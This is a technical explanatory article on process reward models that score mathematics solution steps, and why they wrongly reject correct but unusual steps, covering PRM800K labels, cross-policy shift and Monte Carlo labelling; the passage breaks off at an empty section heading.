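# Process reward models that reject correct but unusual solution steps

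## How step-scoring models work and what a wrongly rejected step is

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that developers have retrained to read a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and score each step for correctness. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide another model as it writes a solution, and to reward good reasoning in training. A PRM makes a false acceptance when it scores an incorrect step as correct, and a false rejection when it scores a correct step as an error. Some papers call a false rejection a "false negative" because they treat a correct step as the positive case, while others call it a "false positive" because they treat a detected error as the positive case. The term "false rejection" avoids this ambiguity.

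False rejection matters most when the step is unusual, meaning that it is valid but its method, wording, length or place in the argument is rare in the PRM's training data. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame training solutions that come from too few sources, some blame labels that measure something other than correctness, and some think the verifier is too weak to follow the step. Others think false rejection is a smaller problem than PRMs accepting far too many incorrect steps.

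### The policy, the step and the verifier

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares how different language models solve this problem: Five different numbers, added in pairs, give the sums 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107, 108, 109 and 111. Which is the largest of the five?

The usual solution starts by adding all ten sums, which gives 1056. Each number occurs in four of the pairs, so the five numbers together make 1056 / 4 = 264. The two smallest add up to 101 and the two largest to 111, which leaves 52 for the one in the middle. The second-largest sum, 109, has to be the middle number plus the largest, so the largest is 57. (The five are 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57.)

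The language model that writes such a solution is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the situation so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies it to written reasoning by treating each line as one action, so the policy takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. A step is therefore usually the text between two line breaks. Steps defined this way reflect layout more than logic, and one policy may use five lines for reasoning that another writes in one.

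The alternative to a PRM is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from final answers. Developers sample many solutions, check each final answer by machine against the known one, and train the model to predict whether it is correct. This takes little labeling work, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labeled correct. A PRM needs a label for every step, which takes more work but shows where a solution went wrong. On grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer error rates, which were 14.8% when an ORM helped choose among the policy's solutions and 14.1% when a PRM did. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used far more step labels and a harder benchmark, MATH, and their PRM did much better than the ORM. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it found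 a correct answer to 78.2% of 500 held-out problems.

### From two tokens to a score

A language model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. To turn the model into a PRM, developers let it read the problem and the solution up to step t, and then look at just two logits, one for a "+" token that stands for "correct" and one for a "−" token that stands for "incorrect". A softmax converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues define it in this way, with z₊ and z₋ for the two logits:

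r(t) = exp(z₊) / ( exp(z₊) + exp(z₋) )

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of about 2.9 in favour of "+" gives a score of 0.95, and a gap of about 1.4 in favour of "−" gives 0.2. The last layer varies between designs. For example, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the part of the network that predicts tokens with two small layers that output the score directly. A generative verifier differs more, since it writes out its reasoning about the step before giving a verdict.

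Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between scores and labels. With y(t) = 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for one labelled incorrect, the loss for a solution is

−Σ [ y(t) · log r(t) + (1 − y(t)) · log(1 − r(t)) ]

which is small when the scores sit near the labels and grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. The sum runs over steps in the training set and no others. For a step unlike any of them, the loss puts no direct constraint on the score, and everything depends on how well the network generalises.

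Zhu and colleagues define a step's label as covering the whole solution up to and including that step, so every step after an error also counts as incorrect. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train only to locate the first error, arguing that the correctness of later steps becomes ambiguous. A low score can therefore be a false rejection only if all the earlier steps are correct, so a low score for valid algebra built on a wrong equation does not count as one.

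### From step scores to a choice

To compare whole solutions, developers must reduce a list of step scores to one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest step score. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the lowest score with the average of all step scores and the score of the last step.

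Suppose a correct solution has ten steps and the PRM gives each of them 0.95. The product of the scores is about 0.60. If the PRM gives one of these valid steps 0.2 instead, the product falls to about 0.13. The last column of the table adds a competing solution with a wrong answer, whose ten steps all look passable and score 0.85 each.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | One of the ten at 0.2 | Wrong rival, ten steps at 0.85 |
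|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 (if the rejected step is not the last) | 0.85 |

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N full solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If that score is the product or the minimum of the step scores, a single false rejection can make a correct solution lose to a wrong one. A false rejection has little or no effect on the average or the last step's score, but neither would a real error in the same place. The product also falls with length, so twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36, which penalizes a policy that writes in short lines. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind. In their test, the rule hardly mattered, with 78.2% of problems solved under the product and 77.6% under the minimum, though the PRM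 was scoring the same policy that had written its training solutions.

Beam search uses the scores earlier, while the solution is still being written. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, and the search keeps only those with the best scores and has the policy continue from them. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, a search with sixteen candidates and four continuations per survivor keeps four candidates at every step. The search drops a low-scored path before the policy can write later steps that might make up for the low score.

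### Where the labels come from

Step labels come mainly from human raters, Monte Carlo sampling, or a strong language model acting as judge. Human raters read a solution and mark its steps. For Monte Carlo sampling, Shao and colleagues had a second model, the completer, continue the solution eight times from a given step, and they labelled the step by whether these continuations reached the known answer. If three of the eight reach it, the "soft" label is 3/8, while the "hard" label is 1, since one success is enough. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as judge. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, check each step of about 860,000 solutions.

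A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. Zhang and colleagues would call a model that predicts this chance a value model and reserve "PRM" for a model that judges the current step, but Gadetsky and colleagues note that some papers define PRMs as value functions. The distinction affects which rule in the table above to use. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the product and the minimum suited PRMs trained on human or judge labels, while PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did best with the last step's score, which already estimates the chance of a correct answer.

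### PRM800K

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with their paper. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. All of the solutions were generated by one version of GPT-4. The researchers had trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material to improve its reasoning, then fine-tuned it to put each step on a separate line.

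The solutions are also not a random sample of what that policy writes. About 95% of the labels come from a second phase, in which the researchers mostly showed raters solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current PRM scored highly. They expected to learn most from these because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. A PRM trained on this set therefore gets many correct steps, but they come mostly from solutions that later fail, and all are in that policy's style.

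Raters gave each step one of three ratings, which the paper calls positive, neutral and negative and the data files record as +1, 0 and −1. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and fitting in its context, and contains only computations that a reader can verify easily. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. The example on OpenAI's page for the dataset concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The policy first restates the task, and the rater gives that step a 0 because it is correct but makes no progress. The proposal to factor both numbers into primes also gets a 0. The policy then writes 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000. The rater gives that step a −1 and stops labelling, as raters did at the first error throughout the second phase.

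Two of the rules affect unusual steps in opposite ways. The raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one path. (Uesato and colleagues had shown their raters the reference solution.) This protects valid but unexpected methods, but the requirement that steps be easy to verify works against them. Under the second-phase instructions, raters have about thirty seconds to check a statement, or longer if they are rusty in the field, and must mark a step bad if checking it would take paper and pencil. They must also mark suggestions bad if they are unreasonable for the problem. A negative label in PRM800K can therefore mean that a step is true but too briefly explained. If a PRM learns to score such steps low, its scores are consistent with the instructions the raters were given.

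### Correct steps and useful steps

A less usual way to start the problem of the five numbers is to count the odd sums, which make up six of the ten. Two whole numbers have an odd sum only when one is odd and the other even, so if k of the five numbers are odd, there are k(5 − k) odd sums. This equals six only when k is two or three, so two or three of the five numbers are odd.

The step is valid, but it assumes that the numbers are whole, which the problem does not state. They must be whole because every pair has a whole sum, so either all five numbers are whole or all five end in a half, and five numbers that end in a half cannot total 264. If the solution omits this argument, the step has a gap and a low score from the PRM is arguably justified, but if the solution includes it, a low score is a false rejection.

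It is harder to tell whether the step is useful. On its own it does not identify any of the numbers, but a solver who keeps thinking about odd and even can finish without using the total again. Call the numbers a, b, c, d and e in rising order. The two smallest sums are a + b = 101 and a + c = 102, and the two largest are c + e = 109 and d + e = 111, so a, c and d have the same parity and b and e have the other. The third-smallest sum, 103, must be either a + d or b + c. Since a + d is even, it is b + c. The three equations in a, b and c give c = 52, so e is 109 − 52 = 57. This solution does not use the count of six odd sums that began the approach. The count is correct and suggested a useful approach, but it could be cut from the written solution.

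The labelling schemes treat such a remark differently. A PRM800K rater could justify labelling it 0 or +1. Shao and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so their label would depend on whether the completer can get to 57 from there. Uesato and colleagues count a step as a major mistake if it states something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution, and the parity remark does neither. Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps as correct and as incorrect when they computed scores. Counting them as correct did slightly better when step scores were multiplied together (78.2% against 77.4%), so they kept that convention. From here on, false rejection concerns only correctness. A PRM that scores the parity step as an error has falsely rejected it, whether or not the step helps.

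### Four senses of "unusual"

A step can be unusual in its method, such as using parity instead of the total. Models differ in the methods they use. On the same five-number problem, Zhu and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tended to analyse and calculate, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could only enumerate and answered wrongly. However, a PRM can still recognise a valid solution that uses an uncommon method. Lightman and colleagues show a simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100° through a series of non-obvious identities. Their policy solved this problem in only 0.1% of attempts, but the PRM still ranked the valid solution first. They chose the example by hand, so it shows only that such recognition is possible. The solution also came from the policy that had written the training solutions, so its style was familiar even though its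 method was rare.

A step can be unusual in its wording or length even when its mathematics is ordinary. One writer puts "total 1056/4 = 264, middle 52, largest 57" on a single line, and another spreads the same work over eight. Liu and colleagues compared two PRMs that one group had built on the same base model but trained on solutions from different policies. Steps averaged 46.6 tokens in one training set and 58.4 in the other. When each PRM guided the same policy with the same search budget, the one trained on longer steps led to solutions nearly twice as long. The training sets differed in more than step length, and Liu and colleagues say only that the data may be the reason. A PRM with this kind of bias would give steps lower scores because of how they are written.

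When a PRM scores solutions from a policy it was not trained on, the method and wording of the steps tend to change together. This change in the distribution of steps is called cross-policy shift, or "step OOD" (out-of-distribution) by Zhu and colleagues, and it is separate from a change of questions. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on questions from recent school and competition examinations, where it chose correct solutions for 72.9% of the questions, against 63.8% for the ORM. Their own policy had written those solutions too, so the result does not test cross-policy shift.

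Exploratory and self-correcting steps are unusual because of their place in the argument. A solver might write, "Suppose the largest is 56. Then the others are 55, 53, 52 and 49, but no two of these add up to 103, so try 57." Nothing here is false, but the supposition leads nowhere. Under the PRM800K instructions, raters can still give the top rating to a reasonable attempt in what proves to be the wrong direction, because the model should learn to recover from failed attempts. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, the supposition looks like a major mistake, since the solver has to undo it. A low score for "suppose the largest is 56" may therefore be a false rejection under the PRM800K instructions but correct under Uesato and colleagues' rule. Lightman and colleagues report one success with exploratory steps. In a problem about inverses modulo 23, the policy fell back on guess-and-check,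 and their PRM accepted every guess, including the failed one.

Finally, the verifier may be unable to follow a step. The pairwise sums of a set of numbers determine the numbers uniquely unless their count is a power of two. Five is not a power of two, so a solver can write down 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57, check the ten sums, cite this theorem and stop. A verifier that neither knows the theorem nor can prove it cannot tell this step from a bluff, even though the step is short and plainly worded and the arithmetic is trivial. Human raters have the same difficulty, and under the PRM800K instructions they should rate the step as bad if a quick search does not turn up the theorem.

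## The case that training solutions come from too few sources

In 2018, researchers who proposed training agents with learned reward models warned that such models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. They wanted a reward model to be accurate even in states the agent had never visited, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to explore better ones. They saw no principled way to achieve this. For a PRM, the state is the problem and the steps so far, so a new policy gives the PRM new states on every problem, including those the PRM was trained on.

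Some researchers attribute false rejection to training sets that contain only the solutions one or two policies tend to produce, although each problem has many correct solutions. Correct steps in such a set also share features unrelated to correctness, such as a typical length, a layout or naming the variables first. A PRM can lower its training loss by relying on these features. It then gives a low score to a correct step from another policy that lacks them, even if the underlying network could evaluate the mathematics correctly. If this explanation is right, training on more varied solutions should fix the problem. Scores should also get worse when the solutions come from a different source but the questions stay the same.

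### Seven PRMs on other models' solutions

Liu and colleagues call a PRM "on-policy" if it scores solutions from the same policy that produced its training solutions, and "offline" if it scores solutions from another. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), their example of the on-policy case, trained a PRM on samples from PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and used it to choose among that model's solutions. The PRM greatly outperformed an ORM, and its lead grew with the number of samples. But training a new PRM for every policy is expensive, so developers often apply a published PRM to a different policy. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works.

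Their policies were Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested these on the 500 held-out MATH problems and the harder problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With budgets of 4 to 256 solutions per problem, they compared best-of-N, beam search and a version of beam search that splits the search into independent subtrees. They also included majority voting, which picks the most common answer without using a verifier. The last column of the table describes the search results on the MATH problems for one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

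| PRM | Base model | Who wrote the training solutions | Search with the Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics | Poor, even below majority voting |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics | Poor, even below majority voting |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | deepseek-math-7b-instruct | Poor, even below majority voting |
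| Skywork-PRM-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 1.5B and 7B | A fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen2-Math models | Improves clearly with budget |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B and 72B | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | Improves clearly with budget |

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the policy, search scaled well only with Skywork-PRM-7B and the two Qwen PRMs. On AIME, larger budgets made it much more likely that at least one sampled solution was correct, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only moderately. The policies could often produce a correct solution that the PRMs failed to select.

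When a result falls below majority voting, ignoring the PRM and counting answers would have worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to cross-policy shift. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-N mostly beat search. Liu and colleagues reason that using an offline PRM to select each step is likely to trap the search in a local optimum, where each step scores best among its neighbours but the path leads to a poor answer.

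The table fits this explanation only in part. None of the seven PRMs learned from solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so all of them were offline for that policy, yet four still worked. Those four each learned from several models, while the three that failed each learned from one, which is consistent with the explanation. But the four also share a base model specialised in mathematics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the base may matter, because a PRM built on the same Qwen base and trained on PRM800K, whose solutions all come from GPT-4, generalises better than PRMs built on Mistral or Llama.

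Results that Zhu and colleagues report on ProcessBench show how large this difference is. On this benchmark, a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The PRM trained on PRM800K reached an average F1 score of 56.5, while the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs scored between 26.6 and 31.5. Because all four learned from a single policy's solutions, the number of sources cannot explain the gap, much of which must come from the human labels, the base model or both.

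Comparisons between published PRMs usually have this weakness. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) notes that the ready-made PRMs in its comparison were trained on different questions and different solutions. It therefore also retrains two rival methods on the same data as its own PRM, and tests every PRM on solutions from three policies. Liu and colleagues did not control for the number of sources in a similar way.

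The two RLHFlow PRMs are unusual because their base model is the same Llama model that served as the policy. Before PRM training, this model could already write solutions in the style it would later score. Their poor performance as verifiers suggests that the problem arose during that training, either because the solutions lacked variety or because the labels were wrong.

Search can also fall below majority voting because the PRM accepts wrong steps. In one example, Liu and colleagues used beam search with the Llama policy to find the least positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, which is 2220. Under RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, the search ended at 660, which contains a 6. The PRM contributed to this error by giving only 0.42 to the correct opening step, that the number must be divisible by 10 and by 3 and so needs a 0, and 0.87 to the step that announces 660. With RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B,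 the same policy reached 2220, but that PRM also gave 0.89 to the false claim that a number must end in 0 to be even.

Another of their results also points to false acceptance. When Skywork-PRM-7B picked the solution with the highest minimum step score, accuracy on the MATH problems was 83.0%, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the figures were 87.4% and 87.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the language-model judge that Qwen's developers used to remove wrong steps labelled as correct from the training data. High scores from that PRM are therefore more trustworthy. This explanation does not depend on whose style of solution the PRM was trained on.

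### Over-criticism and three other failures

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sort the faults they saw into four types. "Over-criticism", their name for false rejection, is a low score for a mathematically correct step. "Error neglect" is a fairly high score for a clear mistake. "Error localization bias" places the low score on a step other than the one with the decisive error. "Scoring bias" is a large difference in score between equally correct steps, for instance because one is longer.

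Their example of over-criticism is a solution to the exercise "simplify √242". The policy factors 242 into 2 · 11 · 11, rewrites the square root with these factors, takes the 11 outside and states the answer, 11√2. Every step is correct. The process reward model gives 0.90 to the introductory sentence, 0.88 to the factorisation and 0.84 to the rewriting, but only 0.53 to the simplification and 0.46 to the final answer.

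Unfamiliar style is a poor explanation for this drop. The solution uses a standard textbook method. Its layout, with numbered steps under bold headings, might not appear in the PRM's training solutions, but the earlier steps have the same layout and score well. The example does not identify the PRM, so readers cannot check what those training solutions looked like. With a cut-off at 0.5, the effect is mild, because the PRM accepts the simplification and rejects only the restated answer. The drop would do more harm when solutions are compared, because under the minimum rule this solution scores 0.46 and ranks below any wrong solution whose steps all score 0.5.

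An error-neglect case from the same appendix is more severe. The problem gives a triangle with a right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7, and asks for DE. The policy uses EF/DE for sin D instead of EF/DF, where DF is the hypotenuse, and gets 10 instead of √51. The PRM gives the step with the wrong ratio a score of 0.90 and the wrong answer 0.99.

Liu and colleagues illustrate each type of mistake with one or two solutions and give no counts. These examples show that PRMs make such mistakes, but not how often, or whether over-criticism is more common on another policy's solutions than on familiar ones. They also report that all four types occur both on AIME problems, which were not used in PRM training, and on problems from MATH, which was, so none of the four requires unfamiliar questions.

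### A preference for a certain step length

The comparison of the two RLHFlow PRMs is better evidence for a learned preference, because Liu and colleagues held the base model, the policy and the search budget fixed. As described earlier, the PRM trained on longer steps led to solutions nearly twice as long. Whole training solutions averaged 236.9 tokens for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and 333.1 for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B.

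The steps in the second set are about 25% longer and the solutions about 41% longer, but the outputs differ in length by almost 100%. A learned preference for longer text could widen the gap because beam search keeps only a quarter of its candidates at each step, so even a slight bonus for length would affect the selection repeatedly as the solution grows.

However, the two training sets came from different models, which differ in more than the length of their solutions. One may explain its steps more fully or solve more of the problems. A PRM that rightly gave thorough reasoning higher scores would also lead the search to longer solutions. In the multiple-of-30 example, the longer solution was the correct one (2,419 tokens against 890). But Liu and colleagues found that search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B used more tokens than search with Skywork-PRM-7B for nearly the same accuracy.

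Researchers would have to give a PRM the same step in a short and a long version to settle the matter. One of the scoring-bias cases comes close to this. In the problem, someone has seven bags with equal numbers of coins and then finds a bag of 53 more. The coins now total more than 200 and can be divided equally among the eight bags. The task is to find the smallest number of coins the owner could have had before the find. Two solutions reach the correct answer, 203. The first ends with a 31-token step that only states the answer, and that step scores 0.68. The second does the substitution, the inequality and the last multiplication in one 283-token step, which scores 0.12.

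A long step has more places for an error, so a somewhat lower score is reasonable. In the first solution, the same work takes three steps, which score 0.79, 0.51 and 0.68. If these are independent probabilities, the chance that all three steps are correct is their product, about 0.27. The PRM gives the combined step less than half of that. The mathematics is the same and the writing differs mainly in where the steps break, so this is the paper's clearest example of a correct step scored low for its form. However, it is only one example, and Liu and colleagues chose it to illustrate the fault.

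### Unfamiliar steps and unfamiliar questions

Zhu and colleagues separate cross-policy shift, which they call "step OOD", from "question OOD", which arises when the problems differ from those in training. To show question OOD, they used a language model to convert questions from three datasets into vectors and plotted them in two dimensions. Grade-school word problems, MATH problems and olympiad problems formed different distributions, with the MATH and olympiad problems closer to each other. Their evidence for step OOD is the five-number problem described earlier, which different models solved in different ways. They conclude that a PRM trained on one model's solutions is out of distribution when it guides another model, and they designed a PRM that looks up similar questions and steps before it scores. They extend the claim to models of different sizes because small models write shorter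 chains of reasoning. However, Liu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM could usefully guide a 72-billion-parameter policy.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by a different group (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), similarly distinguishes "response OOD" from "question OOD" and adds "domain OOD" for a change of subject. It reports that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured steps, while Qwen models tend to write longer responses with some "cognitive behaviors", such as checking their work and backtracking. The survey warns that a reward model trained on Qwen-style solutions may therefore misjudge solutions by Llama.

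The survey's figures for response shift are weaker support than they appear, because neither experiment behind them measured how well a PRM scores steps. Levine and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy at 72.3% on familiar prompts and responses. Accuracy fell to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones, but by only about two points when they translated the prompts into other languages. This is weak evidence that reward models are more sensitive to responses than to questions, because random words damage a text, while a correct solution in another model's style is undamaged. Lin and colleagues did test responses from a different policy, and found the survey's other figure, a drop of up to 7%. But they studied implicit reward models, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces from comparisons of whole responses.

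Researchers have more directly tested the effect of changing the questions, and the best-known result is from Lightman and colleagues. They used questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, which American school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. All the questions appeared after the researchers had compiled the pre-training data, so the models could not have seen them. The paper's text gives 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. For each question, the PRM chose from 100 solutions.

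| Examination | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues conclude that their PRM tolerates a modest distribution shift. The samples are small, and the PRM beat majority voting in physics by two questions. Still, it came first in all four groups, even though PRM800K contains no chemistry or physics.

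The policy that generated the steps in PRM800K also generated these solutions, so their style was not new and the result doesn't count against the narrow-data view. A defender of the view can even cite it as support, since the PRM handled new subjects when the solutions came from the same policy.

Later work has found mixed results when PRMs are applied to new kinds of questions. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) reports that scores from a PRM trained mainly on mathematics correlate with the correctness of the final answer on graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and everyday reasoning questions (StrategyQA). *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tests whether a PRM chooses better than an ORM from 64 solutions. Its PRMs, which had process labels only for mathematics, consistently beat the ORMs on MATH, but results on GPQA and programming problems were inconsistent. The 9-billion-parameter PRM beat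 the ORM in programming and lost on GPQA, while the 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse. The two papers can both be right, because correlating with correctness is easier than beating an ORM. The survey cites a similar finding by Zeng and colleagues, whose mathematics PRM carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Large enough changes in the questions do make PRMs less accurate, so attributing a fall in accuracy on a new benchmark to unfamiliar steps requires further evidence.

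### A new writer for the same questions

Testing the prediction that scores get worse when only the writer changes requires an experiment that holds the questions fixed. The results are hard to interpret if one model both writes the solutions and completes them to produce Monte Carlo labels, because replacing that model changes the labels along with the style, and either change could affect the scores. *PRM-BAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one model in both roles to build its training data for models that reason about images and text. It cut solutions into steps of a fixed 30 tokens, which leaves a PRM little chance to learn a preference for a certain step length, but switching to another model would still have changed both the style and the labels.

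*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that a PRM trained on solutions from a fine-tuned Mistral model improved both Mistral's and another policy's results on MATH, but improved Mistral's more. The paper attributes the difference to the labels, because Mistral was the weaker model and could not reach the right answer from certain steps. The PRM had therefore probably learned to score those steps low, so a stronger policy that could finish from them would get low scores for good steps.

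*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) comes closer to isolating style because it compares the long "thinking trajectory" that a reasoning model writes first with the same model's polished final response. Trajectories branch, return to earlier steps and revise assumptions, which final responses rarely do, and most existing PRMs learned only from final responses. When the researchers used such PRMs to select training examples for smaller models, the smaller models did worse. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored only the final responses, it separated the work of two strong models more clearly, and the loss in the smaller models shrank. The questions and the models that wrote the text stayed the same while the kind of text changed, so this result supports the narrow-data view for exploratory and self-correcting steps. It does not measure false rejection, however, because a trajectory contains real errors that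 the model later corrects, and a low score for one of those is accurate. Trajectories may also be harder for any verifier to follow, whatever its training data.

One experiment by Lightman and colleagues offers some evidence against this case, although they did not design it to test cross-policy shift. To avoid the cost of human raters, they used their large PRM to label solutions by a much smaller model, pre-trained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. The large PRM had been trained only on the large model's solutions, not the small model's. Even so, small PRMs trained on its labels clearly beat reward models trained on final answers, at every amount of data. A severe cross-policy failure would have spoiled those labels. But the small model was similar in design to GPT-4, and the researchers had trained both models to put each step on its own line, so their solutions probably differed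 only slightly in style.

A change of policy can lower scores even when the PRM finds nothing unfamiliar. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes this explicit for PRMs that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Let r be the PRM's score for a step, q₁ the chance that the policy behind the training labels finishes correctly from that step, and q₂ the same chance for the policy now in use. Then

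r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The paper calls the first bracket "PRM uncertainty" and the second "policy uncertainty". An unfamiliar style can only affect the first, because it makes the PRM misjudge the labelling policy's chance of success, which is what it learned to estimate. The second is the difference in ability between the labelling policy and the new one. Suppose the labelling policy finishes correctly from an unusual but valid step in two of eight attempts and the new policy in seven of eight. A PRM that has learned its task perfectly gives the step 0.25, which is 0.625 below the new policy's actual chance of success. The first bracket is zero, so the whole error comes from the second. More varied training solutions would not change that score as long as the same weak policy supplied the labels.

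## The case that the labels measure the chance of finishing, not correctness

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels can reject a correct step even if it has learned those labels perfectly. If the completer (the model that continues the solution) cannot finish from a valid step, that step gets a low label, and the PRM learns to score steps like it low.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object on principle to Monte Carlo labels. A step's label can change when a different model continues the solution, even though whether the step is correct depends only on the reasoning.

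### From success rates to labels

Let p be the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step. The completer makes K independent attempts, and k of them succeed. The soft and hard labels are then

soft label = k / K

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

On average the soft label equals p. The hard label is 0 only if every attempt fails, and the probability of this is

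P(hard label = 0) = (1 − p)^K

Neither formula includes the correctness of the step, which affects the label only through p. The table shows what happens to a correct step at four values of p.

| Completer's success rate from the step | All 8 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail | Soft label after very many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.06 | under 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
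| 1% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eight attempts per step is a common choice. At a success rate of 5%, eight attempts give the correct step a hard label of 0 about 66% of the time, while 64 attempts do so only about 4% of the time. More attempts therefore make hard labels less noisy, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. Bringing the chance of a false 0 below 5% takes 59 attempts at a success rate of 5% and 299 at a success rate of 1%. If the completer can never finish from the step, the label will be 0 regardless of the number of attempts.

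More attempts make a low soft label a more precise estimate of p but do not raise it, so a correct step with a 5% success rate ends up with a label of 0.05.

Small error rates also add up over a solution. Suppose five correct steps each have a success rate of 30%. With eight attempts per step, the chance that at least one step gets a hard label of 0 is about 26%. Zhang and colleagues delete all steps after the first 0, so one such label also removes the correct steps after it from the training data.

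The same formula applies to wrong steps, because a completer sometimes corrects an earlier error. If it recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, that step receives a hard label of 1 with probability 0.34 after eight attempts and 0.96 after 64. Extra sampling therefore reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* treats the soft and hard labels as two ends of a scale. When each attempt counts as 1 or 0, its label reduces to

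label = (1/η) · ln(1 − p + p · exp(η))

where η is a number that the developer chooses. As η approaches 0 the label approaches p, and as η grows the label approaches 1 for any p above 0. A step with a success rate of 5% gets 0.14 at η = 2 and 0.70 at η = 10, the two values the paper used in its main experiments. How harshly the label treats a step that the completer rarely finishes is therefore a setting, and the paper found that the best setting varied with the questions (1 or 2 for MATH, 15 for grade-school problems). A step that the completer never finishes gets 0 at every setting.

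### Which correct steps get low labels

The success rate is usually lowest when most of the work remains, so correct first steps on hard questions are the most likely to get low labels. The rate also depends on the method a step uses. In the problem of the five numbers, suppose the solution opens by noting that two or three of the numbers are odd, but the completer has mostly learned to start by adding the ten sums. If it ignores the remark and adds the sums anyway, its success rate is about the same as on the bare question. If it tries to continue with parity and often fails, the rate falls. The remark is equally true in both cases, but the label depends on what the completer does next.

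Monte Carlo labels risk penalising an unusual step only when it uses an unfamiliar method and leaves the completer a lot to do. If a solution lists 50, 51, 52, 54 and 57 and cites the uniqueness theorem, the completer only has to output the largest number, so the label will be close to 1 even if the theorem was absent from the completer's training data. The label would be just as high if the solution cited a theorem that does not exist.

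### Comparing the labels with human judgement

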